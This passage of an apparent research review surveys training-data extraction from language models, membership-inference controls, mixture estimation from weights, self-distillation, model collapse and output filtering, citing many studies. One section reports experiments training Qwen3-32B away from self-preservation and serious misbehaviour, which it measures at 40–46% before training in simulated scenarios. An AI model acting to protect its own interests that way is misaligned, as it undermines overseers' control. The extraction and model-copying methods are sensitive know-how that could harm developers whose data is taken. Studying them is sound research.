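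Two experiments suggest that masking reduces what a model remembers. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to rewrite emails, some of which had a four-digit code. The code was always in the answer, where the loss applied. If the masked input also contained the code, models failed to recall it later from the rest of the email, even after seeing it many times in training. If the input left the code out, so the model had to predict it from details such as the sender's name, recall could become reliable. When the code is visible, copying it is enough to lower the loss, so training does little to store it in the weights. An SFT question is also fully visible while the model learns the answer, but the parallel is loose because questions are much more predictable than random digits.

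*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared masked and unmasked training in four combinations of model and dataset. In all four, masking reduced the share of training questions that could be extracted nearly word for word.

A simpler explanation for OLMo 2 is that its mid-training data contained much of the same kind of material, and the loss at that stage covers every token, including the questions. Both datasets draw on FLAN, a large collection of older language tasks rewritten as instructions. The SFT mixture has 89,982 FLAN examples, while the mid-training data have 17 billion FLAN tokens, about 13 times as many tokens as the whole SFT dataset. Each mid-training run behind the 13B model went through all of this FLAN text at least once. Several of the printed matches contain phrases such as "Random thoughts" and "Stream of consciousness first", which look like FLAN's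 stock prompts. The mid-training data also include about 230 million tokens of maths problems that GPT-4o wrote from personas, the method also used for 219,940 of the SFT examples.

A sample that matches an SFT example may therefore be text the model memorized during mid-training. To check, one could prompt the OLMo 2 base model, which has had mid-training but no SFT, with a plain opening such as "Question:" and compare its output with the SFT data. If the base model produces the same near-copies, SFT is not needed to explain them.

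### Likelihoods after reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning only rewards the model's own answers, yet samples from Open-Reasoner-Zero also contained training questions word for word. Barbero and colleagues calculated the probability of each of the 142,770 training questions under both the Qwen2.5 7B base model and Open-Reasoner-Zero. Many questions were more likely under Open-Reasoner-Zero, and for some the probability rose from $10^{-11}$ to $10^{-5}$.

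That is a millionfold increase. If these are the probabilities that the model writes the question directly after the template's opening, a question at $10^{-5}$ would appear about once in 100,000 samples, and one at $10^{-11}$ about once in 100 billion.

For a 40-token question, a starting probability of $10^{-11}$ means that the base model already gave each token a probability of about 53% on average, and $10^{-5}$ means about 75%. Long questions with random-looking numbers are not normally that predictable. Either these questions were short and formulaic, or the base model had already memorized them in pre-training and reinforcement learning made them easier to extract.

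A third possibility is that every maths question became more likely. Open-Reasoner-Zero was trained on maths problems that followed one template, so it may have learned to associate that template with maths in general. Barbero and colleagues measured only questions from the training set, so their figures are consistent with both this explanation and memorisation.

### Texts the model never saw

The missing comparison can change the conclusion, as Banaei and colleagues showed in October 2026 with the coin-flip experiment on OLMo 2 1B mentioned earlier. They started with 7,814 pairs of documents, mostly arXiv papers, Wikipedia pages and StackExchange posts. The documents in each pair came from the same kind of source and were similar in length and in how predictable they were to the model. A coin flip decided which one went into the mid-training data, where the inserted documents made up 0.135%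 of the 50 billion tokens. Everything else stayed the same, including the order of the data. The Allen Institute's own run served as the control.

They measured each document's gain, the difference between the two models in average log-probability per token:

$$\tau(d) = L_{\text{treated}}(d) - L_{\text{control}}(d)$$

The effect of training on a document is its gain minus the gain of its held-out partner. For 4,832 pairs whose inserted document was new to the model and appeared once, the average effect was 0.0221, which makes each token about 2% more likely. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85% of pairs.

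But held-out arXiv papers, which neither model had seen, also gained 0.0421 on average, because the treated model had trained on other arXiv papers. Training on a specific paper added only 0.0232. Without the held-out papers, someone comparing the two models would have attributed the whole increase to memorisation, though most of it came from familiarity with the genre. In one test, Banaei and colleagues compared sets of 13 unseen arXiv papers with unseen StackExchange posts, and the method wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials.

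With proper controls, evidence about a single document was weak. A random inserted document scored higher on the test statistic than a random held-out one 77% of the time. The threshold mentioned earlier caught 3.8% of the inserted documents and wrongly flagged 1% of the others. If only one in 500 of the documents tested had been in the training data, more than 99% of those flagged at that threshold would be false alarms. Methods without a comparison model did little better than chance.

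Repetition made documents much easier to detect. For arXiv papers, the effect grew in proportion to the number of copies. Detection rose from 6% for one copy to 14% for two, 41% for four and 79% for eight, though there were only about 100 pairs at each of the higher levels. SFT usually makes several passes over its data, so its examples may be easier to detect than documents a model saw once.

Banaei and colleagues also put both models through OLMo 2's full post-training, and 89% of the average effect remained. Traces of mid-training therefore remain in the finished model, so it is a realistic source for some of the extracted text. The study used a small model and measured probabilities rather than generated text, so its numbers do not apply directly to the 13B samples.

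### Estimating the mixture from the weights

A developer's secrets include the proportions of its data, such as how much of it was maths. *WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, July 2026) presents a method that estimates these proportions without generating any text. The method needs the weights of the base and fine-tuned models, plus some examples of each kind of data that might have been used.

1. Blend the two sets of weights in 15 different proportions, to imitate the unknown path that training took from one to the other.
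2. At each blend $\tilde\theta_t$, calculate the direction that leads to the fine-tuned model, $v_t = \theta_{\text{fine-tuned}} - \tilde\theta_t$.
3. For each example, calculate the parameter change that would reduce the model's loss on it, and measure how far this change points along $v_t$.
4. Average the results for each kind of data. Kinds that made up more of the training set should point more strongly towards the fine-tuned model.
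5. Convert the averages into proportions, either with a fixed formula or with a small neural network trained on models whose mixtures are known.

Step 3 uses an inner product of the same type as the one in the masking argument, but here the researchers actually calculated it.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on BERT (2018) and GPT-2 Small (2019), language models that are tiny by current standards. They used four text-classification datasets with three to ten categories and treated each category as a kind of data. For each dataset, they fine-tuned each model on 40 different mixtures of 5,000 examples. The table gives the average error per category, where 0.05 means five percentage points.

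| Method | BERT | GPT-2 Small |
|---|---|---|
| Guess equal shares | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| Count the examples that seem to have been in training | 0.063 | 0.141 |
| WARP with the fixed formula (best version) | 0.086 | 0.127 |
| WARP with a trained network (best version) | 0.046 | 0.104 |

The trained network's error is about a quarter lower than the counting method's. *WARP* states that the fixed formula also beats every baseline, but on BERT the counting method is clearly better. On GPT-2 Small, even the best version is off by ten points per category, compared with fifteen for guessing equal shares.

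These errors are too large for some important questions about copying a model. The constraint examples that probably explain OLMo 2's IFEval score make up 3.2% of its SFT data, and an estimate with an average error of 4.6 points could easily miss them. The user also has to supply the list of possible categories, so the method cannot detect any category missing from that list. Huang and colleagues leave large models and multi-stage training to future work.

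### What a match proves

The strongest matches reproduce errors in the training text. In the arithmetic example, the worked solution in the training data has lost its exponents, so $6^4$ appears as 64, and the model's version contains the same error. The sari question repeats the training question exactly, including its broken grammar. A model that was only writing new problems in a familiar style would be very unlikely to produce these details, so it must have seen the text or a copy of it. But these old public problems circulate in several collections, and the match can't show which collection or training stage the model learned them from. This would matter in a dispute over whether someone used a particular dataset.

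An embedding score above 0.95 without any copied details is much weaker evidence. It shows that the model can write examples of the same type as the developer's, which may be all a competitor needs, but a model trained on similar data from elsewhere might score just as high.

The OLMo 2 data could be used to find out how often that happens. The Tülu 3 team took 100,000 conversations for its SFT mixture from a pool of 241,307 in WildChat. The remaining conversations, minus any used in other training stages, come from the same source but were never in the SFT data. Someone with the million samples could calculate their coverage of each group. If the samples covered both groups equally well, the matches would reflect a shared style and subject matter. Any extra coverage of the conversations used for SFT would measure how much of the SFT data the model remembers.

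## Does it matter which model wrote the answers? Experiments with own, foreign and repeated outputs

Extracted text can be useful for training whether or not it repeats the developer's data, but its usefulness may depend on which model wrote it. In the OLMo 2 experiment, that model was closely related to the student. In other experiments, models have trained on their own answers, on answers from unrelated or stronger models, and on self-generated data for several rounds. Answers that resemble the student's own writing generally damage its existing skills least, but the student learns more about the task from answers written by a better model.

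### Repairing a pruned model

Developers can shrink a model by pruning it, for example by deleting some of its layers. In *Self-Data Distillation for Recovering Quality in Pruned Large Language Models*, Thangarasa, Venkatesh and colleagues (2024) removed two to ten of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They then tried to recover the lost quality with SFT on 50,000 examples from OpenMathInstruct, a public maths dataset.

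The pruned models were trained either on the dataset's answers or on versions that the unpruned Llama model had rewritten in its own words, with the dataset's answer in its prompt. If a rewritten solution reached a different result, the researchers used the dataset's answer instead. The scores below are averages over six benchmarks, on which the unpruned model scores 69.4. The recovered share here is measured from the pruned model's score before training.

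| Layers removed | No training | Dataset's answers | Rewritten answers | Recovered with dataset's answers | Recovered with rewritten answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.2 | 59.6 | 65.5 | negative | negative |
| 4 | 64.1 | 58.7 | 64.8 | negative | 13% |
| 6 | 51.8 | 56.7 | 63.3 | 28% | 65% |
| 8 | 48.9 | 53.0 | 59.9 | 20% | 54% |
| 10 | 46.4 | 47.6 | 55.9 | 5% | 41% |

Training on rewritten answers recovered about 65% of the accuracy the model lost when six layers were removed. Thangarasa and colleagues emphasise that the trained model kept 91% of the original's accuracy, but this is a worse measure of the training's effect because the model had kept 75% without any training.

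The GSM8K scores show how much the wording of the training answers can matter. With two layers removed, the model still scored 67.4 before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on the dataset's answers lowered this to 45.0, even though the training data and the test were both maths. Fine-tuning on the rewritten answers raised it to 70.0. With six layers removed, the model scored only 1.3 before fine-tuning, 43.8 after fine-tuning on the dataset's answers, and 66.6 after fine-tuning on the rewritten ones.

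The advantage was smaller for a second model, Mistral 7B Instruct. With six layers removed, training on the rewritten answers recovered 19% of the average score it had lost, while training on the dataset's answers recovered 8%. In this experiment, the dataset supplied the rewriting model with questions, a solution to work from and a result to check against, none of which are available to a model that samples freely from its chat template.

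### How training on its own samples can change a model

The pruned models had lost something that the original's answers could restore. It is less obvious why an intact model should improve by training on its own answers. In the simplest case, it shouldn't. Let $p_0$ be the model's distribution over answers to a prompt, and $p_\theta$ the distribution of the model in training. The average loss on samples from $p_0$ is

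$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_0}\left[-\log p_\theta(y)\right] = H(p_0) + \mathrm{KL}(p_0 \,\|\, p_\theta)$$

Training does not affect the entropy $H(p_0)$. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two distributions are and is zero only when they are identical. A model that trains on its own unaltered samples starts with $p_\theta = p_0$, so its loss is already as low as it can go, and only random noise in the samples can change the model.

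A copying experiment is different because the student starts as a base model. Its divergence from the source model is then large, and training pulls the student towards the source. With unlimited data and perfect training, the student would behave exactly like the source on the sampled prompts.

An intact model changes only if the samples differ from what it would normally write. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) changed the samples only through the sampling settings. The Apple researchers sampled one solution to each of about 10,000 competitive-programming problems, removed empty answers and one-line stubs, and fine-tuned the same model on the rest. They did not run or check any of the solutions.

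Six models were tested on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems. Version 6 has 131 problems and version 5 has 374. Each score is the percentage of problems solved in one attempt, averaged over ten attempts.

| Model | Version 6, before | Version 6, after | Version 5, before | Version 5, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 42.4 | 55.3 | 45.8 | 54.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 34.0 | 41.5 | 34.3 | 45.7 |
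| GPT-OSS-20B | 69.1 | 74.4 | 67.6 | 70.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 12.7 | 16.2 | 12.7 | 13.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 54.5 | 57.8 | 59.6 | 63.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 66.1 | 68.2 | 69.1 | 69.9 |

All six models improved on both versions, though some gains were tiny. Qwen3-30B-Thinking gained 2.1 points on version 6, which is fewer than three problems. Zhang and colleagues also searched for good sampling temperatures on version 6 itself, which may have inflated the 12.9-point headline gain. The 8.5-point gain on version 5 is probably a safer estimate.

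Adjusting the temperature at test time might give the same improvement with less compute than fine-tuning, so the original models were also tested at a range of temperatures. Qwen3-30B-Instruct never scored above 43.5, 11.8 points below its fine-tuned version. Fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-Thinking, however, scored only 1.1 points above the original model at its best temperature.

Their explanation starts with how the samples differ from the model's normal output. At each step, the sampler adjusts the probabilities with a temperature $\tau$ and then discards the least likely tokens. If $S$ is the set of tokens that remain, the model learns to imitate

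$$q(v) = \frac{p_0(v)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{u\in S} p_0(u)^{1/\tau}} \quad \text{for } v \in S, \qquad q(v)=0 \text{ otherwise}$$

Cutting off unlikely tokens has different effects at different points in a program. At some points, which Zhang and colleagues call locks, only one token is right, such as a variable name that the code has already fixed. At others, which they call forks, several continuations could lead to a working program, such as a loop or a recursive function. The cutoff removes nearly all the wrong options at a lock but leaves several good ones at a fork. After training, the model can therefore use a higher temperature to explore options at forks without making as many errors at locks. Changing only the temperature of the original model improves its choices at one kind of point but worsens them at the other.

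They illustrate this with a small artificial model in which success requires the right choice at a starting point, one fork and three locks. The correct token at each lock initially has a 75% probability, so plain sampling gets through all three 42% of the time. After training on truncated samples, the probability rises to 94.8% per lock, or 85% for all three. With the best temperature for each version, the overall success rate rises from 8.3% to 13.8%.

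If this explanation is right, the samples don't have to be correct programs. Zhang and colleagues tested this by sampling at a temperature of 2 without excluding unlikely tokens. About 62% of the outputs contained no usable code, and many turned into gibberish halfway through. Fine-tuning on these outputs still raised Qwen3-30B-Instruct's score from 42.4 to 48.1. The higher score is the best of 100 combinations of checkpoint and test temperature, but 62 of the 100 beat the original model.

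A student can therefore outscore its source without training on better answers than the source normally writes. This mechanism probably helped the OLMo 2 student only a little, since Barbero and colleagues sampled at temperature 1, but Gemini's filtering also changed the distribution of the samples.

The gains may be specific to code. Hao, Liang and colleagues consider it unclear whether the method works elsewhere (*Self-Policy Distillation via Capability-Selective Subspace Projection*, 2026), and *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) reports that training on a model's unfiltered answers can lower its performance. In Zhang and colleagues' tests outside competitive programming, the 30B models' scores changed little, but Qwen3-4B-Instruct's score on shell scripting fell from 47.5 to 31.7. Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 4.7 to 0.3 on one year's problems from AIME, a maths competition, because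 the model often wrote a block of code where the test required a number.

### Answers the student would not have written

Thangarasa and colleagues' pruned models did worse when fine-tuned on answers in someone else's words. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) later found a similar effect in intact models in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*. In one experiment, they wanted to give Qwen3.5-4B a new trait, such as concern for animal welfare. They had different models rewrite GPT-4.1's answers to make the reasons behind the trait more explicit. They then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on each version and tested it on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions unrelated to the trait.

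| Model that rewrote the answers | GPQA, animal welfare | GPQA, self-preservation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, the student itself | 67.2 | 68.9 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, a larger relative | 67.5 | 69.4 |
| GPT-4.1 or Anthropic's Sonnet 5 | 57.1 to 60.4 | 57.1 to 60.4 |

Before training, the student scored between 72.7 and 74.2. All the rewrites did some harm, but those from outside the Qwen family did roughly two to four times as much. The most informative case is the larger Qwen model, which is much stronger than the student but whose rewrites did no more harm than the student's own. The harm increased as the probability the student assigned to the text fell, not with the author's capability. However, de la Fuente and Conmy point out that they did not vary probability separately from authorship.

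The student learned the trait itself better from the foreign answers. On a five-point scale of concern for animals, it scored 2.03 after training on GPT-4.1's rewrites and 1.65 after training on those of the larger Qwen model.

The same trade-off appeared at a larger scale. An earlier project had trained Qwen3-32B on about 10,000 answers by Claude Opus to make it less inclined to protect its own interests. De la Fuente and Conmy repeated the training with several variations. The last column gives the average rate of two kinds of serious misbehaviour in simulated scenarios, so a low rate means the training worked.

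| Training data | GPQA | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | about 40–46% |
| Answers by Opus | 48.0 | 2–3% |
| Answers by Qwen3-32B itself | 60.6 | 12% |
| Answers by Opus, without the 5% of tokens that most surprised Qwen | 63.3 | 4% |
| Answers by Opus, mixed with Qwen's answers to unrelated requests | 68.7 | 4% |
| Answers by Opus, followed by Qwen's answers to unrelated requests | 71.2 | 41% |

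Adding 2,956 ordinary requests that Qwen had answered itself removed nearly all the damage. When Sonnet answered the same requests, the GPQA score was only 38.9, so extra general data was not enough. The formula for the average loss suggests why. The loss on a model's own samples is lowest when the model does not change, so these samples keep it close to its original state while the Opus answers change its behaviour. If the model is trained on its own samples only afterwards, it returns to its original state and the earlier training is undone.

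Part of the lost accuracy came from unfinished answers. In one run on Opus data, the model gave a final answer to about 71% of the GPQA questions, down from 98% before training. A larger token limit would not have helped. The model was also less accurate on the questions it did finish.

The damage was also narrower than the paper's general claim of reduced capability suggests. In the animal-welfare experiment, training on own and foreign answers led to no clear difference on MMLU and about the same loss on MATH. Most copying experiments test MMLU and MATH but not GPQA, so they could easily miss this kind of harm. But a base model has not yet learned the long, structured reasoning that was damaged here, so it has less of that ability to lose.

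Researchers can also keep the answers and change only the training targets. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, An and colleagues, 2026) uses two methods in which a model acts as its own teacher. The teacher is a copy of the student that has the correct answer in its prompt, and the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. The older method, SDFT, does this on answers that the student writes during training, while the paper's own method, GCD, does it on the correct answer. The table shows the results of training two models to use software tools.

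| Method | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, tool use | Llama, IFEval | Qwen3-8B-Base, tool use | Qwen, IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.6 | 54.0 | 55.7 | 40.8 |
| Ordinary SFT | 66.0 | 46.1 | 62.9 | 33.1 |
| SDFT (student's own attempts) | 35.1 | 53.6 | 63.9 | 17.1 |
| GCD (given answers, softer targets) | 67.0 | 47.8 | 65.0 | 32.2 |

With Llama, SDFT mostly preserved instruction following but failed to teach the task. With Qwen, it taught the task but cut the IFEval score by more than half. Uemura and Suzuki (2026) prove in *Learning without Overwriting* that, in a simplified model of reasoning, this kind of self-distillation forgets less than SFT because it changes only the steps for which the teacher has a hint. The Qwen result shows that real models don't always follow this pattern. Instruction following is also fragile, since every method lowered it for both models.

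### Learning from a stronger model

Even if foreign answers do harm, many developers train on them because they are often better than the alternative. Kessler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models*, fine-tuned four small models, each on a different reasoning task. For each task, they compared training on 1,000 questions with their original answers and training on the same questions with answers by a stronger model, usually GPT-4o. The stronger model's answers gave better results on all four tasks.

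Kessler and colleagues attribute this to better formatting and worked-out reasoning, since some of the original answers had no reasoning steps. The learning rates they chose are consistent with this explanation. For the model trained on the easier MATH problems, the best learning rate for the original answers was a hundredth of the best rate for GPT-4o's answers, so the original answers seem to have been most useful when they changed the model very little.

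This does not contradict the findings on GPQA, because Kessler and colleagues tested each student on the task it had trained for, while de la Fuente and Conmy tested an unrelated skill. Training on a stronger model's answers can improve the skill those answers demonstrate and damage others at the same time.

The older literature gave a pessimistic picture of how much a weak model can learn from a strong one. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of data from ChatGPT and similar sources. Crowd workers rated the trained models' answers as competitive with ChatGPT's. But on tasks that the data did not cover well, the models closed little or none of the gap between their base models and ChatGPT. They learned ChatGPT's confident style without becoming as accurate.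 Using a better base model helped more than adding imitation data.

Later results support part of this conclusion. For example, Magpie's Llama 3 student models matched Meta's model on answers scored by a judge, but not on school maths. Reasoning seems to transfer, though, when the examples target it. Kessler and colleagues got the following scores with up to 10,000 examples.

| Task | Student | Student's score | Teacher's score |
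|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Mistral 7B Instruct | 80.6 | 94.9 |
| MATH, three easiest levels | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 56.1 | 91.8 |
| ProntoQA (logical deduction) | Qwen1.5 7B Chat | 96.9 | 98.9 |
| Game of 24 (reach 24 with four given numbers) | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 85.0 | 22.6 |

In the Game of 24, the student did far better than its teacher, OpenAI's o3-mini. The researchers created new puzzles by working backwards from known solutions and checked the teacher's answers with a program, so the student trained on much better data than the teacher would have produced alone. A student can therefore exceed its teacher's average score when the teacher's answers can be checked.

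When OLMo 2 13B wrote the samples for the 7B student, the student gained none of the larger model's lead on the knowledge benchmarks MMLU and PopQA. This fits the 2023 finding that models learn style more easily than facts from another model's outputs. It also suggests that copying a model from its own base is easier than imitating a stronger model, because the base already has most of the source model's knowledge.

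### From Self-Instruct to repeated rounds

In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) used 175 human-written tasks to prompt the original GPT-3 to produce about 52,000 new instructions with answers. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on this output. Its score on a benchmark of unfamiliar tasks rose from 6.8 before fine-tuning to 39.9 after. An early version of InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained from GPT-3 with private user data and human annotations, scored 40.8.

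That is a recovered share of 97%, but it is less impressive than it looks because part of GPT-3's low starting score may reflect only the form of its answers. When human raters judged answers to a new set of tasks, Self-Instruct was about five points behind InstructGPT.

If one round of self-written data helps, more rounds might help further. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried five rounds in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*. They started with a set of checked human data. In each round, the current model wrote new questions, OpenAI's gpt-5-mini checked and standardised the answers, and the researchers added the results to the earlier data. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the starting model on all of it. The scores are averages over GSM8K, MATH, GPQA and MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), with three runs per method.

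| Model | Start | Human data only | Human data plus Self-Instruct | Human data plus KITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 71.1 | 71.9 | 71.5 | 72.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 59.5 | 60.7 | 60.0 | 61.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 46.3 | 47.5 | 46.7 | 48.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 43.5 | 44.6 | 43.9 | 45.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B Instruct | 57.2 | 58.5 | 57.6 | 59.2 |

Five rounds of Self-Instruct made all five models worse than training on the human data alone, while KITE, the researchers' own method, made all five better, though every difference was under one point. One row of the Qwen3-1.7B results calls for caution because another method in the comparison has exactly the same four scores as training on human data, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

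KITE changes which questions enter the training set. It estimates which skills the model lacks from its pattern of errors and has the model write questions about those skills, raising the probability of less likely tokens as it writes. It then keeps questions on which the model's own attempts disagree moderately, because these are neither trivial nor too hard to solve. Targeting weak skills matters most. Without that step, Llama 3 8B averaged 43.2, slightly below its starting score.

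Luo and colleagues argue that training on ordinary self-generated data improves a model's strong skills and worsens its weak ones. In one test on GSM8K, Llama 3 8B improved at problems about money and data but got worse at algebra and scheduling. Without guidance, a model tends to write the kinds of questions it already handles well.

In Luo and colleagues' experiment, gpt-5-mini helped with the answers, so it is not a pure case of self-training. They acknowledge this and describe their work as a study of self-generated questions. All the synthetic methods had the same help, so the help does not explain why KITE did better than Self-Instruct.

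### How rare cases disappear

When each model in a chain trains mainly on the previous model's output, quality can deteriorate from round to round, which researchers call model collapse. Luo and colleagues credit Shumailov and colleagues (2024) with showing that such training gradually erases the less likely parts of the original distribution.

Extending the earlier OLMo 2 example shows how this happens. If the source model writes constraint examples at a tenth of their original rate, an average IFEval template falls from about 1,200 examples to 120. If each later model does the same relative to its own training data, and every round produces a dataset of the same size, the second round has 12 and the third 1.2. A given template then has a 30% chance ($e^{-1.2}$) of not appearing at all. If it is missing, the next model has no examples to learn it from and will rarely write any. Even if each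 model writes every type at the same rate as in its training data, very rare types can disappear by chance, and a type that drops to zero is unlikely to return.

Luo and colleagues cite work by Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) showing that the error stays bounded when synthetic data are added to real data instead of replacing them. In the example, all 1,200 original examples would remain in every round's training set, though after five rounds their share would have fallen to a sixth of what it was, or somewhat more with the new examples. Such dilution may be one reason the Self-Instruct models did worse than those trained on human data alone.

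Luo and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B repeatedly on text generated from Wikipedia articles. With ordinary sampling, each of the five successive models was worse than the last at predicting real Wikipedia text. With KITE's sampling method, prediction quality stayed about the same throughout.

Someone copying a model usually has none of the original data. Even a single round of copying can lose rare types of examples, as the OLMo 2 student's IFEval score suggests. For a second attempt, sampling from the original model again would be better than sampling from the copy, because the copy's samples will also lack anything it failed to learn.

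## What a second model's filter adds and what it lets through

Most copying experiments run the samples through a second model before training. This filter model may discard bad examples, correct their mistakes or rephrase them. How much of the student's performance comes from the source model depends partly on which of these the filter does.

### Discarding, correcting and rewriting

When OLMo 2 answers the sari problem with 324 rupees instead of 342, a second model used as a filter could discard the problem, correct the number, or write a whole new solution. If it only discards, the source model still wrote every word the student learns from. If it corrects or rewrites, the student learns a calculation that the source got wrong and the filter model got right, so the student's scores depend on both models and can't show what the source's own data would achieve. The "processing" that Barbero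 and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 do could include discarding, correcting and rewriting.

Discarding examples also passes on some of the filter's knowledge, though much less than correcting them does. Each decision to keep or drop an example carries at most one bit, and the student only learns from answers the source was able to write. But a source can often write better answers than it usually does. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, trained a small model to calculate the eigenvalues of 5×5 matrices. Its ordinary answer was within 1% of the truth for 20.2% of the matrices. When it produced 50 candidates for each matrix, at least one was that close for 60.4% of them, but the candidate the model rated most probable was that close for only 19.2%. A filter that recognises right answers could therefore triple the accuracy of such data without writing any of it. This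 means a student trained on a strong model's selection is not a pure reproduction of the source, though it is closer to one than a student trained on the strong model's corrections.

### How filtering thins out hard material

Suppose the source answers a type of question correctly with probability $p$. The filter keeps a share $t$ of the right answers and a share $f$ of the wrong ones. The accuracy of the examples it keeps is

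$$\frac{pt}{pt + (1-p)f}$$

and the denominator is the share of all examples that survive. The table uses $t$ = 0.9 and $f$ = 0.2, so the filter wrongly rejects one right answer in ten and wrongly accepts one wrong answer in five.

| Source's accuracy | Accuracy after filtering | Share that survives | Right and wrong answers kept per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99% | 87% | 855 and 10 |
| 70% | 91% | 69% | 630 and 60 |
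| 20% | 53% | 34% | 180 and 160 |

The filter removes about two thirds of the examples for questions the source model often gets wrong, and nearly half of the answers it keeps for those questions are wrong. If half the samples came from questions the source answers correctly 70% of the time and half from questions it answers correctly 20% of the time, the harder questions would make up only 33% of the filtered data. A more accurate filter would reduce that share further, to 22% if it made no mistakes.

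The calculation is optimistic about hard questions because it assumes the filter is as accurate on them as on easy ones. If the filter accepted 40% of the wrong answers to hard questions, only 36% of the hard examples it kept would be right.

Thinning could be one reason why the OLMo 2 student gained on the grade-school problems in GSM8K but lost on the competition problems in MATH. Checking this would require knowing how many samples Gemini rejected at each level of difficulty, which Barbero and colleagues don't report.

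Setting a quota for each type of example is a simple way to keep easy types from dominating the filtered data. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this with computer-generated images of handwritten digits, keeping the best 10% of each digit rather than the best 10% overall. A quota for each type of instruction would do the same for extracted text, although it can't supply types that the source never produced.

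### When checking helps

In the formula above, filtering multiplies the ratio of right to wrong answers by $t/f$, which is 4.5 in the example. Feng and colleagues study a simple case where a student learns to sort items into two classes from unlimited synthetic data. They prove that the student becomes perfectly accurate if right labels outnumber wrong ones after filtering, and gets every item wrong if wrong labels outnumber right ones. With the example's filter, the switch comes when the source is right $f/(t+f)$ = 18% of the time, so even a very imperfect filter can make a poor source good enough to train on. Real students should change less abruptly, because their data are limited and most questions have more than one possible wrong answer.

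A stronger model can be a worse filter. In Feng and colleagues' experiment on news summaries written by Llama 2, a student trained on the summaries Llama 3 selected did worse than one trained on those Llama 2 selected.

Yi and colleagues studied what happens over many rounds of generating, filtering and retraining. They used linear regression, where the "model" is a list of coefficients. Let $D_k$ be the expected squared distance, after $k$ rounds, between the model's coefficients and the ones the filter judges by. Yi and colleagues prove that

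$$D_k \le \rho^{2k} D_0 + \text{sampling noise}$$

for some $\rho$ below 1. The model therefore moves towards the filter's beliefs in every round, whether or not they are true. A slightly biased filter helps at first by removing noise, but the gains stop and may reverse as the model takes on its bias. One round, as in the copying experiments, takes the model only part of the way.

Their experiment with digits shows how much a generator can learn from a filter that only keeps or drops its images. They trained an image generator on 500 real images, then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own filtered output. Its final score on a standard measure of distance from real images was 21.2, where lower is better. A generator trained on all 60,000 real images scored 17.6. Without a filter, the images deteriorated badly. But the filter had been trained on all 60,000 images, so the generator was learning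 indirectly from data it had never seen. Filters trained on fewer images helped less, and with weak ones the generator stopped improving early or even got worse.

Stricter checking can also increase a model's error, according to *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026). Sheen and Zhou too analyse linear regression, with a filter that knows the true answers and accepts anything within a set distance of them. The error in each generated answer combines the model's own mistake with random noise added during generation. An answer can pass because the model's mistake was small or because the noise happened to cancel it, and the model learns much only from the second kind. With little noise and a strict threshold, the filter mostly keeps questions that the model already answers well. Some noise therefore helps, although too much hurts. When training updates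 only some of the coefficients, tightening the threshold first lowers the prediction error and then raises it.

*Escaping Collapse* (Amin, Babakniya and colleagues, 2025) analyses a procedure that keeps a model's correct answers and sends the questions it fails to an outside source instead of discarding them. Even if only a small fraction $\beta$ of the outside answers are right, the model eventually answers almost everything correctly. The paper calls this requirement "nearly minimal", but the procedure can still take a lot of computation. For $\beta$ = 10%, the bound guarantees 99% correct answers after 74 rounds, with about 180 attempts at each question per round if there are 10,000 questions. The proof assumes a perfect check of the model's answers and a model that fits its training data exactly. In the paper's experiments, concentrating outside help on the hardest questions improved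 performance.

Filtering answers often makes little difference. In *OpenThoughts* (2025), Guha, Marten and colleagues ran more than 1,000 experiments on training data for reasoning, usually with DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher. None of the many methods they tried for checking and filtering answers gave a significant improvement, though selecting questions by difficulty or by the length of a model's response did help. One possible reason, suggested by the first row of the table, is that a filter has few errors to remove when the teacher is usually right. Filtering can also hurt by removing useful examples. In *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers* (2022), students trained on every solution with a correct final answer did 5–11% better on questions about dates than students trained only on solutions whose reasoning people had also checked.

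Filtering can thus add a great deal or almost nothing, depending on the source's accuracy and the filter's knowledge. To show which applies to them, the extraction studies need to run the same pipeline without a filter or with a weaker one. Barbero and colleagues report neither control, for SFT or for reinforcement learning. Using the source model as its own filter would be especially informative, because everything the student learned would then come from the source. The Magpie experiments include an unfiltered student of Llama 3 8B, which scored only 0.7 points below the filtered one on AlpacaEval 2, so chat style, at least, doesn't depend on filtering.

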